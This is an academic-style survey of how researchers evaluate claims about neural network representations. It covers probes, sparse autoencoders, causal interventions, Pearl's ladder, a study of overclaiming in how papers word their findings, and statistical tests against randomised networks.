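# Evaluation criteria for understanding learned representations in neural networks

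## Learned representations and the research programmes that study them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Engineers choose the number of layers and the kind of arithmetic each one does, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine exactly what each layer computes. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The lists of numbers produced between input and output are the network's learned representations. Any information the network has extracted from an input, such as that a photograph shows a dog facing left, must be somewhere in these lists.

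Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only a neural network's training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms that come out of it. Several groups of researchers have tried to make sense of the representations that networks learn, but they disagree on what would count as success. The main programmes are disentanglement, causal representation learning (CRL) and mechanistic interpretability. They share many tools and much of their vocabulary, which makes it easy to miss that they address different questions.

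### From an input to a vector

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a notation that fits most networks. Call the input a₀. The first layer computes a₁ = f₁(a₀), the next computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the last layer, whose result is the output. In a simple layer, every number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one, with negative results replaced by zero. Each such number is an activation, and the unit that computes it is a neuron. A layer of 500 neurons thus turns each input into 500 activations, which one can treat as a vector, a point in a space with 500 axes. A representation is such a vector considered as carrying information about the input or the task. (Usage varies. Joshi and colleagues keep the word for what results when a further map acts on the raw activations.)

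*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy world in which each picture shows one object on a grid. The object can move sideways or up and down, and its colour can change in steps. Without the vertical movement, two numbers, position p and colour c, describe every picture completely, however many pixels it has.

Now suppose that one network has a layer whose activations are (p, c), where p is position and c is colour. A picture with p = 3 and c = 1 gives the vector (3, 1). A second network has a layer whose activations are (p + c, p − c), so the same picture gives (4, 2). A later layer that needs the position gets 3 in both networks, by reading the first number in the first network and taking half the sum of both numbers in the second. With their later weights adjusted like this, the two networks give the same output for every picture,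 so they have the same training error. Training error therefore gives no reason to expect the first network rather than the second, in which no single coordinate stands for position or colour. Even in the first network, the activation for position isn't labelled, so someone has to identify it by varying the pictures and observing how it changes.

The point holds well beyond toy worlds, and *Understanding Language Models 1* (Song, 2026) gives its general form. If a representation x is a sum of directions W in amounts A, so that x = WA, then x = (WR)(R⁻¹A) for any rotation R. The same vector therefore has infinitely many descriptions, and the network behaves the same under all of them. In practice, some operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, act on each neuron separately and can give the neurons' own axes a special role. Even so, there is enough freedom in choosing the axes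 that one cannot simply assume an axis means something.

Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The sentence "The new telescope was praised by astronomers" is in the passive voice and the past tense, has positive sentiment and is about science. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) study these four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain) in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. A language model turns the sentence into vectors of hundreds or thousands of activations at every layer. Its training text had no grammatical labels, but if tense helps to predict the next word, information about tense is probably somewhere in those vectors. That information may be spread over many activations, each of which also varies with other things.

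### Several concepts in one neuron

An obvious first step is to examine neurons one at a time and find what makes each of them respond. This sometimes works. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found families of neurons that respond to curves, with each neuron responding to curves at a particular angle. But it also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite this neuron as strongly as possible showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not responding to some subtle feature that they all share.

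Researchers call a neuron with several meanings polysemantic. Such neurons are an obstacle to understanding a network because their ambiguity multiplies. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Much current work therefore uses the feature as its unit of analysis. A feature is a direction or subspace of the representation, or one output of a method that searches for such directions, and it may or may not line up with a neuron.

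Olah and colleagues offer an explanation for why training would produce such a mixture, using an example from InceptionV1. They found a neuron that detects cars fairly cleanly, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car information is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and explained it as a way for the network to use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs seldom occur in the same place, so later layers can still tell which is present. Geometry also helps, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Sharkey and colleagues state the superposition hypothesis more generally: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is active only rarely.

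Distributed representations, an older idea than superposition, also involve shared neurons. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) praised them in *Representation Learning*. Each concept uses several units, and each unit serves several concepts. Ten on-off units can distinguish ten categories if each category has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 patterns if they combine freely. A shared unit can still be readable. For example, a unit for "red" serves both apples and fire engines and still means red. Superposition is harder to interpret because the meanings that share a unit are unrelated.

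### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers in this field often use probes, which are small models trained to predict a concept from a representation. A probe is often no more than a weighted sum. For example, researchers might collect a network's vectors for thousands of sentences whose tense is known, train a probe on them, and test it on new sentences. If the probe predicts tense well, the vectors contain information about tense, though the network may not use it.

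A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of features, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping most features at or near zero for any given input, in the hope that each of the few active features represents a single concept. Song argues that researchers can prefer one coordinate system to all its rotated alternatives because of this sparsity requirement. Probes and SAEs are both featurizers, which map raw activations to proposed features.

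With an intervention, researchers change something inside the network instead of only reading it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the usual measure. Run the model on an input x, note some measure m of the output while an internal component z has its natural value z₁, then set the component to another value z₂, let the rest of the computation run on, and take the difference:

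m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The word "do" marks a value the experimenter has imposed. A large difference shows that the component matters to the output for that input and replacement value.

### Disentanglement

Researchers in disentanglement ask whether each factor behind the data has its own coordinate in the representation. A factor is a variable assumed to have generated the data, such as an object's colour. Higgins and colleagues trace the idea back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, but Bengio and colleagues largely set out the modern programme. They described an image as the product of light sources, shapes and surface materials that interact in complicated ways. For instance, a shadow can look like the edge of an object that is not there. For them, a good representation would separate these sources and keep all of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones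 a later task will need. This differs from the older goal of making a representation ignore lighting or viewpoint. A classifier can be trained to minimise its errors, but Bengio and colleagues did not have an equivalent objective for separating factors.

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) modifies the variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of latent variables and rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder's training objective rewards good reconstruction and penalises latent variables that deviate from a standard distribution in which all of them are independent. *β-VAE* multiplies this penalty by a number β. At β = 1 this is the ordinary method, and on photographs of celebrities it produced a latent variable that mixed the angle of the head with emotion, glasses and gender. At β = 250, the angle of the head, emotion and hair style were encoded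 in separate variables. The heavier penalty can remove fine detail from the rebuilt images.

They defined success as single latent units responding to single factors and being relatively insensitive to the rest. A year later, a group with some of the same members wrote that the field still had no agreed definition, and offered one based on transformations. Under this definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under one kind of transformation (moving the object sideways, say) and stays fixed under all the others. The vector (p + c, p − c), where p is the object's position and c its colour, meets only the later definition. Both numbers respond to both factors, which the earlier definition rules out. But moving the object shifts the vector along one diagonal and recolouring it shifts the vector along the other, and the later definition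 does not require subspaces to line up with the axes. Which networks count as successes therefore depends heavily on the definition used and the scores researchers built on it.

### Causal representation learning

Researchers in causal representation learning (CRL) ask whether a method has recovered variables that can be treated as causes and effects. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They noted that research on causality usually takes its variables as given (smoking, income, blood pressure), while a camera records pixels. They write an observation as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S's are the causal variables and G is the unknown process that turns them into an image. The task is to recover the S's and the relations among them from X.

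A representation that captures only correlations, not causes, can fail when somebody acts on the world or conditions change. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. In one illustration from research on causal representations, a finger moves and an object falls as a result. Many pixels change at once, but in a description with the right variables, the change is small and it is clear what caused what.

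Formally, each variable follows a rule Sᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ is the set of its direct causes among the other variables and Uᵢ is independent noise. If no variable causes another, the variables are independent, which is the case most work on disentanglement had studied. Schölkopf and colleagues regard this case as too narrow. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, so their presence is statistically dependent, but one may well want a representation to treat them as separate objects. They also concede that fully recovering the causal variables may often be unrealistic. Much of the later literature consists of theorems about when the variables can be recovered, typically up to reordering and rescaling.

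### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a trained network produces its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from earlier work, in which researchers asked why a model made a particular decision rather than how it solves a whole class of problems. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues give an example of why the mechanism matters. A language model may refuse a request because an internal variable tracks toxicity, or only because the request mentions a demographic group. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but the first mechanism is much more likely to generalise to new requests.

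Researchers have inspected weights and activations since at least 1986, when David Rumelhart and his co-authors examined the small networks they had trained with backpropagation. Olah and colleagues did much to shape the current programme by proposing to study trained networks empirically, as biologists study organisms. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits that can be read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They used their account of how curve detectors work to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal. More recently, the programme has turned towards practical uses such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

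### Known factors and finished networks

The programmes differ mainly in what researchers start with. In disentanglement and CRL, they usually train a new representation and can test it on data whose factors they know. Higgins and colleagues illustrate their test with a simulator that picks shape, colour and size separately and draws, say, a small green apple. Because the simulator's settings are known, researchers can check the learned variables against them. In mechanistic interpretability, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues note, the network already exists, and the aim is to derive a simpler causal model of it. Researchers have no list of the concepts a language model computes with, and human guesses about that list can be far off. For example, people might do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with simple carries, but a small network trained on it turned out to rely on Fourier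 transforms. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

"Correct" therefore has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that a representation matches the simulator settings that generated the data, or that a proposed circuit describes the network itself, as a circuit is supposed to do. These can differ because a network may get right answers from quantities that match no simulator setting. Researchers who study a trained network have an advantage that those who study the outside world mostly lack, because they can read every weight, set any activation to any value, and run the computation again.

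The division has exceptions in both directions. The celebrity photographs came with no simulator, so the researchers judged the latent variables by eye. Joshi and colleagues want to apply CRL methods to the activations of language models that others have already trained. Mueller, Lee and colleagues created partial ground truth for language models by generating several hundred thousand sentences from a grammar that fixed each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They could then use these labels to score probes and SAEs on two existing models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, much as one scores a disentangled representation. However, the labels describe only the sentences, and finding out whether either model processes tense separately from sentiment requires interventions on the model itself.

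## What a claim to understand a representation asserts

Suppose a researcher claims to understand how a language model represents refusal, the decision to turn down a request. She might mean only that information about refusal is present, so that a probe could predict from some layer's activations whether the model will refuse. She might mean that she has recovered a variable, meaning that some direction in that layer represents refusal alone rather than a blend of refusal and politeness. She might mean that the network uses the information to produce its answer, or that her account of the computation correctly predicts cases she has not examined. Or she might mean that people can use her finding, for instance to make the model refuse more often.

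One of these claims can be true when another is false. A layer can carry information that the rest of the network does not use, and researchers can often make a model more likely to refuse without knowing how their intervention changes its internal computation. Two researchers may therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether anyone understands a representation.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

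The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, which Joshi and colleagues apply to neural networks. The first rung, association, concerns whether two things vary together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one thing changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether changing one thing would have changed the other in a particular case that has already happened. Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer questions on a higher one.

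The running example is refusal. Let h be the representation at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. With association data, a researcher can compare p(y | h) with p(y). If they differ, h helps to predict refusal, so refusal is decodable from this layer. This alone doesn't justify the claim that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else about the request, such as a mention of weapons, that influences both h and the refusal.

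She intervenes by setting h to a chosen value h̃ and comparing p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. Other pathways may have the same effect, so the result does not show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism. The effect also may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

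For the counterfactual question, she starts from one prompt x₀ that got past the model's refusals, the activations h₀ it produced, and the model's harmful answer y₀. She asks what value of h would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer holds only for that run. To extend it to other prompts, she needs a structural model, an account of how the underlying variables produce one another.

Much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Joshi and colleagues place patching on the rung of intervention, not the counterfactual rung, even though it can be applied to a single prompt. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a counterfactual question is what it would have written had its fifth layer held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's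 method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from the observed run, change the variable, and compute the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out only the second step because it lacks the structural model that the other two need.

This seems too strict for raw activations. A network's output probabilities follow exactly from its weights and its input, so there is no hidden background left to infer, and running the model again with the patch is enough to answer the question. The argument is more convincing for concepts. To find out what the model would have written if it had represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, one has to know which other variables would have changed along with the location, and the patch doesn't determine that. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question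 when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

### How researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also examined how well the wording of published claims fits the evidence behind them. They extracted 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals published from 2021 to 2026. Each claim received one rating for the rung of its method and another for the rung of its wording, according to a codebook that assigns common verbs to rungs.

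| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Linear probes, pictures of attention patterns, lists of active SAE features | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation (disabling a component), steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of whether a mechanism fully explains a behaviour, tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

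A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. One claim had no method to rate. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. In 76 of these the gap was one rung, typically because researchers had described a patching result as a mechanism. In the other 23 it was two rungs, as when researchers with only a probe write that the model "encodes" something. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

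Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims, then seven models, including Opus 4.5, independently rated the same claims. Their agreement was 0.66 on the rung of the method and 0.56 on the rung of the wording, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on how confident they were in the ratings was only 0.11. Opus's average confidence had been 4.9 out of 5 for claims without a gap and 4.0 for claims with a two-rung gap. This may mean that large gaps are harder to judge, or it may only reflect how Opus uses the scale, since the models' agreement on confidence was so close to chance.

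Researchers' choice of verbs probably affects the rate more than the choice of raters does. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" may mean only the circuit they found. The codebook also ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting the gap in 12 claims where it came only from such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. They warn against citing the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and note that several groups have replicated the results of one paper whose wording was inflated. The survey does establish that readers can't tell from the verb what experiment the researchers ran.

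### Levels of claim

The ladder classifies causal questions, but a researcher can be on the right rung and still have the wrong variable. A survey of superposition by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, has a finer scale, with six levels of claim about a feature:

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than one could without them.
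2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated error.
3. Identification: the researcher has recovered the feature's direction itself, up to order, sign and scale.
4. Functional substitution: the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
5. Causal deployment: intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researcher claims.
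6. Mechanistic faithfulness: an account in terms of features predicts the internal and behavioural effects of changes that played no part in constructing it.

The second level mentions the type of decoder because it affects how well features can be recovered, as Shi and colleagues illustrate with a small example. Suppose a single number encodes two on-off features as the first minus the second. It is 1 when only the first is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither or both are on. A decoder that can replace negative numbers with zero, as many network layers do, recovers both features except when both are on. If each feature is independently on for 1% of inputs, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder accounts for only half, however rare the features are. Someone using a linear probe might therefore underestimate how well the network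 represents these features.

Shi and colleagues stress that meeting one of their levels does not necessarily imply meeting another. For example, one can decode a feature's value without being able to determine its direction, and a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

Showing mechanistic faithfulness also takes much more than showing causal deployment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal role and causal relevance. If neuroscientists briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had upset circuits further along, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region does. Similarly, when researchers disable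 an attention head in a language model, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating which operation it is supposed to perform, then deriving from this which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, presents a coarser scale, with three levels at which researchers talk about representation. At the level of information, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the level of usability, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity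 of the objects in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. At the level of use, the state must influence what the system does. Evidence of use can support an account of how a system actually works, whereas evidence of usable information gives an account only of how it might work.

Both scales separate information that is present from information that the system uses, and both require causal evidence for use. Both also make accessibility relative to a decoder. Both groups of researchers say that a higher claim on their scale does not automatically include the lower ones. Baker and colleagues give the example of a mouse imagining a route through a maze, whose brain state may be useful for planning although it carries no information about the mouse's present surroundings. They also deny that the level of use is better than the others. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase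 without knowing its meaning has stored something that does not yet affect their behaviour but will matter when they learn the language, and a researcher who looks only for use would miss it.

Baker and colleagues' scale has no separate level for identification, so it does not distinguish finding the right direction from finding a blend that happens to work. Shi and colleagues do not include a system's goals, which makes it hard to say that a representation is mistaken.

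Baker and colleagues also polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, but nobody reported the reverse. These answers sound more modest than the wording Joshi and colleagues found, although the poll was small and informal. Both findings could hold if researchers publish evidence of information, privately believe that the system uses it, and choose verbs that fit the belief.

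### When a state represents something

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something in the network, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. One can ask about either separately, but to claim that a network represents the past tense is to claim that some vehicle in the network has the past tense as its content.

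*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions that would make such a claim true. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates them in terms of experiments. Let h(x) be the activations for an input x, and let Z be a property such as being in the past tense.

- Information: h(x) carries enough information about Z for a probe to predict it.
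- Use: if an experimenter removes this information from h(x), the model does worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: h(x) can be wrong about Z. To test this, the experimenter takes an input without the property, patches in the information from an input that has it, and checks whether the model now tends to treat the first input as if it had the property.

The third condition is needed because a correlation cannot be in error. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* traces this point back 150 years to the philosopher Franz Brentano. Suppose a brain region responds in exactly the same way to faces and to power sockets that look like faces. Baker and colleagues observe that, judged by information alone, the region correctly represents "a face or a face-like socket". Its response to a socket is an error only if we assume the region has a function, such as detecting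 other people.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a network that computes whether two things are the same, for instance whether two faces have the same expression. One of the network's internal states carries this information, and later steps use it. If the network is in the "same" state when the expressions differ, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them, and this may help explain its wrong answer.

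*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third condition. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so the possibility of error doesn't belong in a test for representation. It also objects to Harding's choice to make the conditions relative to a task, because the same activations could then represent tense for one task but not for another, which would make findings about representation much less general.

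Testing for misrepresentation makes a better experiment than testing for use, because removing information can harm a model for reasons unrelated to that information. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke might stop a frog from catching prey without revealing what the damaged tissue represented. If stimulating the right neurons made the frog snap at a worm that wasn't there, the evidence would be much more specific. Similarly, inducing one predicted mistake in a network is more informative than observing a general drop in accuracy.

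Some of the 76 one-rung gaps in the survey of wording may be disagreements about what "represents" means. The codebook of Joshi and colleagues places the word on the counterfactual rung, but probes and interventions are enough to test all three of Harding's conditions. A patching study with the conclusion "the model represents tense" would therefore have a gap under the codebook, but might have none under Harding's conditions.

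### From understanding to mechanism

Representation is only part of what mechanistic interpretability researchers want to understand. Many of them hold that understanding a network requires a causal-mechanistic explanation, one that identifies its parts and shows how they interact to produce its behaviour. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the case as a single argument, but their papers together suggest this one:

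1. To understand a phenomenon is to grasp an accurate explanation of it.
2. The phenomenon here is how a network generalises, that is, how it handles inputs outside its training data.
3. Many algorithms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so a description of inputs and outputs does not settle how the network works.
4. An explanation of how it works must therefore identify parts inside the network and trace an unbroken causal chain through them from input to output.
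5. Networks that generalise contain parts and interactions of this sort.
6. So to understand such a network is to grasp a causal-mechanistic explanation of it.

The first premise is a common view in the philosophy of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate it with an oracle that makes predictions without giving reasons. Someone could have good grounds for believing the oracle, such as its track record, and still not understand anything it predicts. Behaviour is still relevant under the third premise. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of error, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

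Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the fifth premise with an argument about compression. An equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions over time. The world has many regularities of this kind, so training data do too, and a network generalises to the extent that it has learned them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the resulting internal computation the network's "ur-explanation", and say that an explanation is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. They admit that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

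The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A thing can also be explained by its purpose (the heart is there to pump blood) or by a general law, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers of neuroscience prefer causal explanations that are not mechanistic. On that view, someone who knew exactly how refusal varies under a wide range of interventions would understand it, even without a list of parts. Williams and colleagues reply that much depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism. They also give a good reason to look for mechanisms: knowing the parts shows where to intervene. This makes mechanisms valuable, but not necessary for every kind of understanding. The argument works best if "understand" means "understand how the network computes its outputs", but then the fourth premise is nearly true by definition.

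The two papers differ on whether there is one correct explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the ur-explanation as a single target. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. They draw a comparison with biology, where organs, cells and molecules all have their own mechanisms and no level is privileged. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a network performs only one computation on a given input, but people can describe that computation at many levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever needs it.

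### A lookup table and an unreadable explanation

For a network that does addition on a 12-hour clock, a table with 144 rows, one for each pair of hours, predicts every answer. The table doesn't show how the network adds, because the same table fits a network that adds and carries and one that relies on Fourier transforms. It is therefore behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful. It gives the effect of changing an input but not of changing an activation, and Harding's conditions do not apply to it because it contains no information about internal states.

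A larger table is harder to dismiss if it has a column for every activation and rows for every value to which an experimenter could set each one. It contains the result of every possible intervention, and its intermediate values match the network's exactly, so it meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition of explanatory faithfulness. Shi and colleagues' highest level requires a test on changes that played no part in constructing the table, but no such test is possible because the table already includes every change.

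Ayonrinde and Jaburi can still exclude the table, because they hold that explanations exploit regularities to shorten the data, and the table compresses nothing. They recognise that compression isn't enough. A zip file of the table would be much shorter but no more enlightening. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people to understand. This is plausible but nearly circular, because the argument for mechanism starts from a definition of understanding as grasping an explanation.

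If the labels in the training data are random, a network can memorise them but has no regularity to learn. A table of the memorised inputs and their labels then describes nearly everything the network has learned, though not how it stores and retrieves them.

An explanation can also be true, mechanistic and complete, but too long for anyone to read. A network's weights and operations are already something like this, since researchers know them exactly and still don't understand the network. Even an account in terms of genuine features and circuits might run to a billion steps. It could satisfy every rung of the ladder and all six levels of claim without anyone being able to grasp it. By the first premise of the argument for mechanism, nobody would then understand the network. Understanding therefore depends on a person grasping the explanation, as well as on the explanation being faithful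 to the network.

People could still act on such an explanation. A program could search the billion steps for those that lead from a certain prompt to a refusal, and an engineer could change one of them and get the predicted result. So controlling a network, which some researchers treat as the real test of their work, does not require anyone to understand all of it.

No one knows how much of what real networks do is beyond human understanding. People may be able to cope with long explanations, given enough time and good tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry more about "alien concepts", which a network relies on but which no translation could make intelligible to people. They formulate a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such systems, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi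 don't argue that either form is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is.

Leaving out details can make an unreadable explanation readable, but it also makes the explanation less accurate. How accurate the explanation must be depends on its purpose. A rough one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but guaranteeing that a safety-critical system will never take a certain action requires a far more precise one, which may again be too long to read.

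## Whether information is present and whether the network uses it

How much a probe's success tells us about a representation depends on what kind of probe it is and what we compare it with. A concept Z is decodable from a representation h, relative to a class of predictors, if some predictor g in that class recovers Z from h better than a baseline does. The class might be all weighted sums, or all small networks with one hidden layer. The simplest baseline ignores h and always guesses the most frequent category or, if Z is a number, its average. For numbers, the usual score is

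R² = 1 − E[(Z − g(h))²] / Var(Z)

This is 0 for someone who always guesses the average and 1 for perfect recovery.

Without a limit on the class of predictors, the definition rules out almost nothing. A network computes h from its input x, so h can't contain more information about Z than x does. If no two inputs produce the same h, then h contains just as much information as x, and some predictor can recover any property of the input from it. For example, a strong enough probe can detect dogs from a photograph's raw pixels, but that probe is itself a dog classifier. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that if a language model's representation loses no information about the input, an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

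A narrow class of probes can instead miss information that is present, as a linear probe does with the two features that shared a single number. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case from real language data in which nonlinear probes recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. So a strong probe is better for testing whether information is present, and a weak one for testing whether it is easy to read.

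### Random labels and small probes

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much of a probe's success comes from what the probe itself learns. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them correctly only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model.

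| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was hardly better than the linear one at grammar, but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks "selectivity", a word others use for how well an intervention spares unrelated concepts. Shrinking the hidden layer widened the gap, as did using fewer training sentences or penalising large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably widen the gap. Considering the gap can also change conclusions about the network. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second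 (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to tell apart there.

Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the best control model simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control task ranked a prompt-based probe as the least selective, while another experiment suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. The objection is fair, because the labels depend on word identity, which most representations contain. A small gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is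 therefore ambiguous, though a large one is reassuring. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends considering a probe's accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can game either one alone.

A control works best if it targets the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, so they must detect something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

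Another safeguard is to test a probe on a different kind of data from what it was trained on. At a minimum, the test sentences should use words that weren't in its training data. Otherwise, the probe may have only memorized that "walked" is past tense, without learning a general way to read tense from the activations.

### Untrained networks

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem, because many methods give plausible results on networks with random weights. Maps of the pixels thought to matter to an image classifier can still look sensible after someone randomises its weights. Probes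 can be surprisingly accurate on randomised representations, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that sparse autoencoders often score about as well on random networks as on trained ones. Causal methods have similar problems, since exhaustive searches of toy networks have found several incompatible explanations of the same network, even when its weights were random.

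Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions it should answer (a distribution μ over questions q), which explanations they allow, and how they measure error (D). The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)], with q drawn from μ

An estimate of this kind can go wrong in four ways. There may be too little data, no allowed explanation may fit well, several may fit equally well, or the researcher may have measured something other than what she claims to have measured. A researcher makes this last mistake when she cites a probe's accuracy as proof that a network uses a concept.

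They also propose a significance test. Apply the same method to B randomised versions of the network, count how many score at least as high as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

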